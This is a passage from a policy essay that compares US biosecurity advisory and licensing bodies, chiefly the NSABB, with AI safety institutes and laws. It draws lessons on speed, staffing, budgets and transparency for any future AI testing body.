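The flu dispute shows another limit of the programme. According to NSABB, both teams had worked under its oversight, with periodic inspections. It could control who held the virus and how they stored it, but the dispute was about a description of how to make the virus.

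A single national agency could bring these separate powers together. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, and the biosafety specialist David Gillum have argued for one in the United States. Canada's licensing system is already broader than the US programme. According to Anderson-Samways and Acharya, anyone doing potentially dangerous pathogen research there needs a government licence, even if the pathogen is newly engineered, and must first assess the risks and plan how to control them. A single US agency could close the gaps between existing programmes, but an administration that wanted to weaken oversight would then need to target only that agency.

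### Where current AI bodies stand

Most AI safety institutes have powers closer to the board's than to a licensing agency's. The strongest powers in the table belong to the European Commission and date from August 2026, when The Next Web described them in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The Illinois entry is based on *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The comparisons with biosecurity are inferences.

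| Body or law | Main power | Closest biosecurity counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, United States | Tests models under voluntary agreements with developers | The board, since developers need not follow its findings |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models and publishes research, but is not a regulator | The board, for the same reason |
| Illinois frontier AI law | Requires large developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028 | Select Agent Program inspections, without the licence |
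| European Commission | Can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Select Agent Program's power to suspend a laboratory, without a licence at the start |

The two institutes need access from developers to test unreleased models, and a company that disliked their findings could cooperate less next time. This resembles the board's dependence on NIH, except that the institutes depend on the companies they examine. An audit law reduces the problem by making the examination compulsory, though someone must still act on the auditor's findings.

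### Private money and copied files

Neither the July 2026 policy nor the Senate bill would be a good model for AI, because the leading AI companies do not depend on research grants. Government purchasing may offer more influence. The policy encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures and warns that failing to do so could affect their eligibility for future contracts. A government could set similar conditions when it buys AI services, though a company could still refuse if it valued its freedom more than the contract.

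A licence would cover private companies, but regulators would struggle to control what a company had built once it left the company's hands. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study (Vermeer, 2024), compared the histories of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. The study found that information and other non-physical assets are far harder to govern than physical ones, and that effective controls have tended to focus on physical assets.

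For AI, this suggests that model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, will be harder to control than stocks of a pathogen. A thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place. The difference is one of degree, since pathogens also multiply and the information in the flu papers was itself dangerous. But it is a reason to set licence conditions before a model is released, covering the chips and data centres used for training and the security of the computers that store the weights.

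Vermeer suggests international controls like those on nuclear technology for AI systems that pose serious risks, need substantial resources and depend on equipment that governments can monitor. If dangerous systems become widely accessible, he thinks the governance of genetic engineering may be a better guide.

### The case for staying advisory

Binding powers have drawbacks, and some of the board's strengths came from lacking them. In its 2012 report, the board gave the minority's reasons alongside the majority's and said plainly that the government lacked guidelines for assessing experiments like these. A licensing body that expected to defend its decisions in court might be less open about its doubts.

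An advisory body can also recruit active researchers without asking them to become regulators. The Senate bill would let members keep outside jobs but treat participation in high-risk research as a potential conflict of interest. The rule would address Osterholm's complaint about experts with a stake in the research, but it could exclude some of the people who best understand the experiments. An AI body could lose even more expertise this way, because a few companies employ many of the specialists.

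An advisory committee also costs little to run, because it needs a small staff rather than many inspectors and lawyers. It can correct a mistake quickly, too. The board revised its advice on the flu papers in little more than three months, whereas a formal ban might have taken much longer to lift.

An advisory body has influence only if others are willing to listen. The flu researchers and their editors cooperated with the board, but a company racing to release a model would have stronger reasons to refuse. If a release could make a risk irreversible, someone needs the legal power to block it, even if an advisory committee judges the risk.

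A government can also strengthen an advisory committee by requiring officials to answer it. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires the administration to respond when a presidential advisory committee makes a public report to the President. Within a year, it must tell Congress what it proposes to do or why it will do nothing. This rule does not apply to the biosecurity board's reports because the board advises a department. A year would be too long for decisions about AI models, but a law could give officials a few weeks to accept the committee's advice or publish their reasons for rejecting it.

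## Keeping it timely, staffed and open

A deadline for officials to reply would have made a big difference to the board. After each of the board's three large policy reviews, the government took about as long to act on the advice as the board had taken to produce it, or longer. The board has also gone years without a listed meeting and has lost most of its members.

### Where the time went

The table separates the time the board took from the time the government took. The board's time starts with the request for advice, except in the top row, where it starts with the board's first meeting. Most of the dates come from the National Academies, the board's minutes and *High Risk Research* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

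| Subject | Board's time | Government's time |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of dual-use research | About two years, from June 2005 to the 2007 framework | More than four years to the first DURC policy, in March 2012, and about seven to the second, in September 2014 |
| Gain-of-function research | 19 months, from October 2014 to May 2016 | About eight months to White House guidance in January 2017, and 19 months to the health department's P3CO framework in December 2017 |
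| Review of the DURC policies and P3CO | 12 months, from February 2022 to March 2023 | 14 months to the policy of May 2024, which the government replaced 26 months later, in July 2026 |

The government spent some of its time getting many agencies to agree, which an advisory board cannot do for them. But public controversy also affected the timing. The first DURC policy appeared five years after the board had proposed a framework, in the same month that the board reconsidered the bird flu papers.

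The board's 19 months on gain-of-function research included two symposia at the National Academies and a separate NIH-commissioned study of risks and benefits. Much of the burden of the wait fell on scientists, because the government had paused funding for some of this work. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) reports that NIH identified 21 projects or awards with experiments subject to the pause. Two of the flu projects, first funded in 2013, did not get approval to continue until 2018.

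The 12 months in the bottom row are the most favourable count. NIH had first asked for part of this review in January 2020, but the board stopped work when COVID-19 drew its members into the pandemic response. According to NSABB (2022), when the board met again in February 2022, NIH widened the request and set a goal of finishing by the end of that year. The board voted on 27 January 2023, four weeks late. NIH's *Statement on the Final Report of the National Science Advisory Board* (2023) confirms that the Health Secretary had the final version by 6 March.

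The government then missed its own deadline by much more. The May 2025 executive order called for a replacement policy within 120 days, but the White House took more than 14 months. The replacement, issued in July 2026, gives agencies until mid-January 2027 to publish their detailed rules. Researchers may therefore not have settled rules until almost five years after the 2022 request.

Some of the board's advice has been pending for even longer. In 2016 the board asked the government to find ways to oversee the riskiest gain-of-function research regardless of who funds it, and it repeated the request in 2023. The July 2026 policy leaves privately funded work to an interagency group, which will explore possible measures.

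GAO has had more success than the board in getting its advice adopted. Over about a decade it made 58 recommendations on the safety and security of pathogen research, and by December 2025 agencies had carried out all but nine. GAO can report that figure because it follows up on each recommendation. An AI committee could do the same by publishing a list of its recommendations and what officials had done about each. This suggestion is an inference from GAO's record, and GAO may have succeeded partly because it asks for narrower changes than the board does.

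The effect of a delay depends on whether work can continue in the meantime. Delay stopped research during the funding pause, but until 2012 it let research continue without a federal DURC policy. Where AI testing is voluntary, the developer will usually have released the model before a late report arrives, so a law that sets a deadline for reviewers should also specify what happens if they miss it.

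### Meetings and members

The National Institutes of Health lists 28 board meetings between June 2005 and November 2024. It lists none between 27 November 2012 and 22 October 2014, and none between 11 May 2017 and 23 January 2020. Two more gaps of around two years followed, one during the pandemic and the other after the January 2023 vote. Under the 2024 charter, the board is expected to meet about three times in a fiscal year. By this list, it has reached that number only in fiscal years 2006, 2009 and 2015.

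The list leaves out the closed meeting of 29 and 30 March 2012, at which the board voted on the revised flu papers, and may leave out other closed meetings. It also leaves out the sessions of working groups, which did much of the preparation for the 2023 report. The gaps are therefore periods without a listed meeting of the full board, and some work may have continued during them.

Even so, the first long gap between meetings came at a bad time. In June 2014 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, believing they had killed them. In July researchers found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a Food and Drug Administration cold room. The board's next listed meeting was in October. NIH's page for the board includes a panel's May 2017 report on the smallpox incident, dated almost three years after the discovery.

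The members could not have called an earlier meeting themselves, because the charter leaves that to an NIH official. A law creating an AI committee could let a third of its members call a meeting. It could also name substitutes for members who are unavailable in an emergency. The pandemic kept the board's experts busy with other work just as the public became far more interested in their subject, and AI specialists would probably be just as busy during a serious AI incident. Both suggestions are inferences from the board's record.

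Membership has fallen even faster than the number of meetings. The board had 16 voting members in February 2022, 13 in January 2023 and five in September 2026. All five were already serving in February 2022, so their terms must have run out by February 2026 unless the department reappointed them. Members can stay on until someone replaces them, which lets the board keep operating but also makes it easy to put off new appointments.

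The members who left include a professor of ethics, a specialist in plant disease and a former White House biodefence official. The charter lists ethics and national security among the board's fields of expertise. It also sets the quorum at a majority of the appointed members who are eligible to vote, so three people could now hold a valid meeting of a board designed for up to 25.

The board at least survived the large cuts to federal health advisory committees in 2025. Public Citizen, an advocacy group critical of the administration, counted 273 advisory committees at the Department of Health and Human Services at the start of that year in *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*. The department ended 75 of them during the year, including 49 at NIH. Public Citizen lists the board as neither terminated nor inactive, although the board has no listed meeting in 2025.

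### What the budget covers

The charter estimates that the board costs $147,127 a year to run, which covers members' pay and travel but not staff. It separately allows $43,539 for 0.2 of a staff post, about one day a week. Both figures were estimated in advance, and they evidently leave out large pieces of supporting research, such as the study NIH commissioned on gain-of-function work.

AI safety institutes began with far more money than the board. In 2023 the UK government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became its institute. For fiscal year 2024 Congress provided up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, which is about fifty times the board's combined estimate. Neither figure is a current annual budget. Unlike the board, the institutes run tests, so they needed engineers and computing power.

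A small budget is reasonable for a committee that meets three times a year to discuss policy. It becomes a problem when officials give the committee technical work without the staff to do it, as happened with the board's assignment on AI.

### The assignment on AI

The main concern of the board's assignment on biological AI models is work that could directly help someone design a pathogen with greater pandemic potential or a new toxin. Besides evaluating models' abilities and controlling access to them, the board is to find ways to:

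- measure a model's tendency to help with dangerous biological tasks;
- decide whether and how to release a model;
- check who the users are and detect misuse without much disruption to legitimate work;
- handle published results and datasets that could help someone cause harm;
- match the safeguards to a model's likely risks and benefits.

An AI safety institute faces much the same questions. The assignment cites draft guidance from July 2024, so it can't be older than that. The board's last listed meeting was on 21 November 2024. In September 2026 NIH's page still described the assignment as current and showed no report from it. The page omits several of the board's older reports, so a report could exist without being listed there, but the page does include the 2023 report and would be the obvious place for a new one.

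AI developers release models much faster than the board completes policy reviews. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The quickest of the board's three policy reviews took a year. Not every release brings a new danger, and the board's assignment mainly concerns biological models, which have their own release schedules. But advice tied to particular models would be out of date before the board could finish it.

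The board has worked faster on single cases, such as the flu papers. But according to the National Academies, the department removed the review of specific experiments from the board's charter in April 2012, soon after the dispute over those papers. When a member asked in 2022 whether the board would look at how agencies had approved individual grants, the chair said it would consider policies as a whole.

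An AI body could keep both kinds of work on separate timetables. The full committee might spend a year on testing standards, while a small panel applied the existing standards to a new model within weeks. The July 2026 biosecurity policy similarly requires its review body to have a 30-day procedure for emergencies and urgent national security work, alongside the normal 90-day target. Even 30 days would be long for a company releasing a model every few weeks, so the panel would need access to the model before training ended.

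### Open meetings and secret reviewers

Advisory committee law makes the board fairly open. NIH must give public notice of each meeting and admit the public unless the Health Secretary approves closing the meeting. The public can inspect the board's records, except where the Freedom of Information Act exempts them.

Because of this openness, readers can see who raised which concerns at the meeting of 27 January 2023. NSABB (2023) names nine outsiders who commented on the draft report, including virologists who feared that wider review would slow the response to outbreaks. The minutes attribute most remarks by board members to individuals. Mark Denison, a member, said the proposed scope might be too broad, but the board voted unanimously to accept the report with modifications. The meeting lasted two and a quarter hours, so speakers had little time to change anyone's mind, although NIH had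 also held public sessions in 2022.

By contrast, the federal panel that reviewed projects under P3CO met in private, and the department did not publish its members' names. *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, a report by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, describes how the department withheld the names even from GAO, which asked for them several times. The panel's chair, Chris Hassell, eventually gave some of the names to a congressional committee in confidence.

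Hassell's reason for privacy was safety. He said that NIH staff had received threats because people associated them with gain-of-function research. The department did not show those threats to GAO, but Anthony Fauci, the former head of NIH's infectious disease institute, had told the Senate about death threats against him. The board also found that the private process protected personal and commercial information and helped reviewers speak freely.

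Secrecy also made it hard to judge whether the panel saw the right projects. Funding agencies had to refer research "reasonably anticipated" to involve an enhanced pandemic pathogen, and GAO found that the department had never explained how to interpret those words. NIH had referred three proposals by September 2022, and the total was four by July 2025. The department's website described the outcomes in general terms: three projects went ahead after changes and the fourth received no funding. Without fuller reasons, outsiders could not tell whether so few referrals meant that dangerous projects were rare or that agencies were missing them.

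NSABB's 2023 report called for more openness at the federal and local levels, including a summary of the factors behind each funding decision. The board's minutes record a comment that some people wrongly believed officials made decisions in secret. They had good reason to believe it, because the reviewers were anonymous and deliberated in private.

GAO wanted the department to describe the reviewers' expertise and how they applied the criteria. This was a sensible compromise, because readers could have judged whether the panel was qualified without learning who was on it. The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* noted that GAO and the board had both asked for more transparency. By December 2025 the department had not carried out GAO's recommendations. The July 2026 policy goes further than GAO's request and requires the new review body to name its members.

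Threats do not explain all of the secrecy. GAO found that health agencies had given the White House details of risky projects and their safeguards that they did not publish. Food and Drug Administration officials said they did not publish such information because nobody required them to. Officials at two other agencies supported releasing general information, such as the number of projects turned down because of risk. This suggests that a legal duty to publish would have made the agencies somewhat more open with little risk to security.

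### What an AI testing body could publish

An AI testing body would face the same pressures, with more trade secrets involved. The defaults below are inferences from the biosecurity record.

| Information | Suggested default | Biosecurity precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' names and conflicts of interest | Publish the names unless there is a credible threat, and always publish the reviewers' expertise | The July 2026 review body must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts |
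| Number of reviews and their outcomes | Publish every year | The Federal Select Agent Program reports how many restricted experiments it approved and denied |
| Reasons for a decision | Publish a summary | The board asked for this in 2023 |
| Instructions that would help someone cause harm | Withhold | The board advised this for the flu papers in December 2011 |
| Developers' trade secrets | Withhold | Freedom of information law exempts them |

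Someone still has to decide which details belong in the bottom two rows. A developer has an interest in calling embarrassing results a trade secret, and a testing body that relies on the developer's cooperation has an interest in agreeing. The decision could instead go to an official who does not negotiate access to models, and who must publish a reason for it and reconsider it after a fixed period. The board's rules offer a partial precedent, since NIH must report each year on any meetings it closed.

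The law also treats information differently once a government holds it. The National Academies explain that US agencies must release unclassified records on request unless an exemption applies, but need not obtain research data from scientists to answer a request. A developer might therefore prefer to show government testers its results without giving them copies, which would protect the company but make it harder for the testers to support their conclusions later.

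A current case shows how much can depend on the companies. On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before telling the public. They did not name the algorithms or release their methods, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

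The comparison with the flu papers is an inference. In both cases the public learned the general conclusion but not the method. The companies' decision is easier to defend in one respect, because withholding the methods gives organisations time to move to newer encryption standards that the weaknesses do not affect. Health officials could not replace a population's immunity to flu in the same way. Still, people who run older systems may need to know which algorithms to replace first, much as health officials wanted the missing flu data.

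The flu case left a much better public record of how people reached the decision, including the minority's objections. In the cryptography case, the companies that made the discovery announced it themselves and withheld the details outsiders would need to check their assessment of the danger. An independent committee with security clearances could review that assessment, publish its conclusion and any dissent, and set a date for reconsidering what to release.
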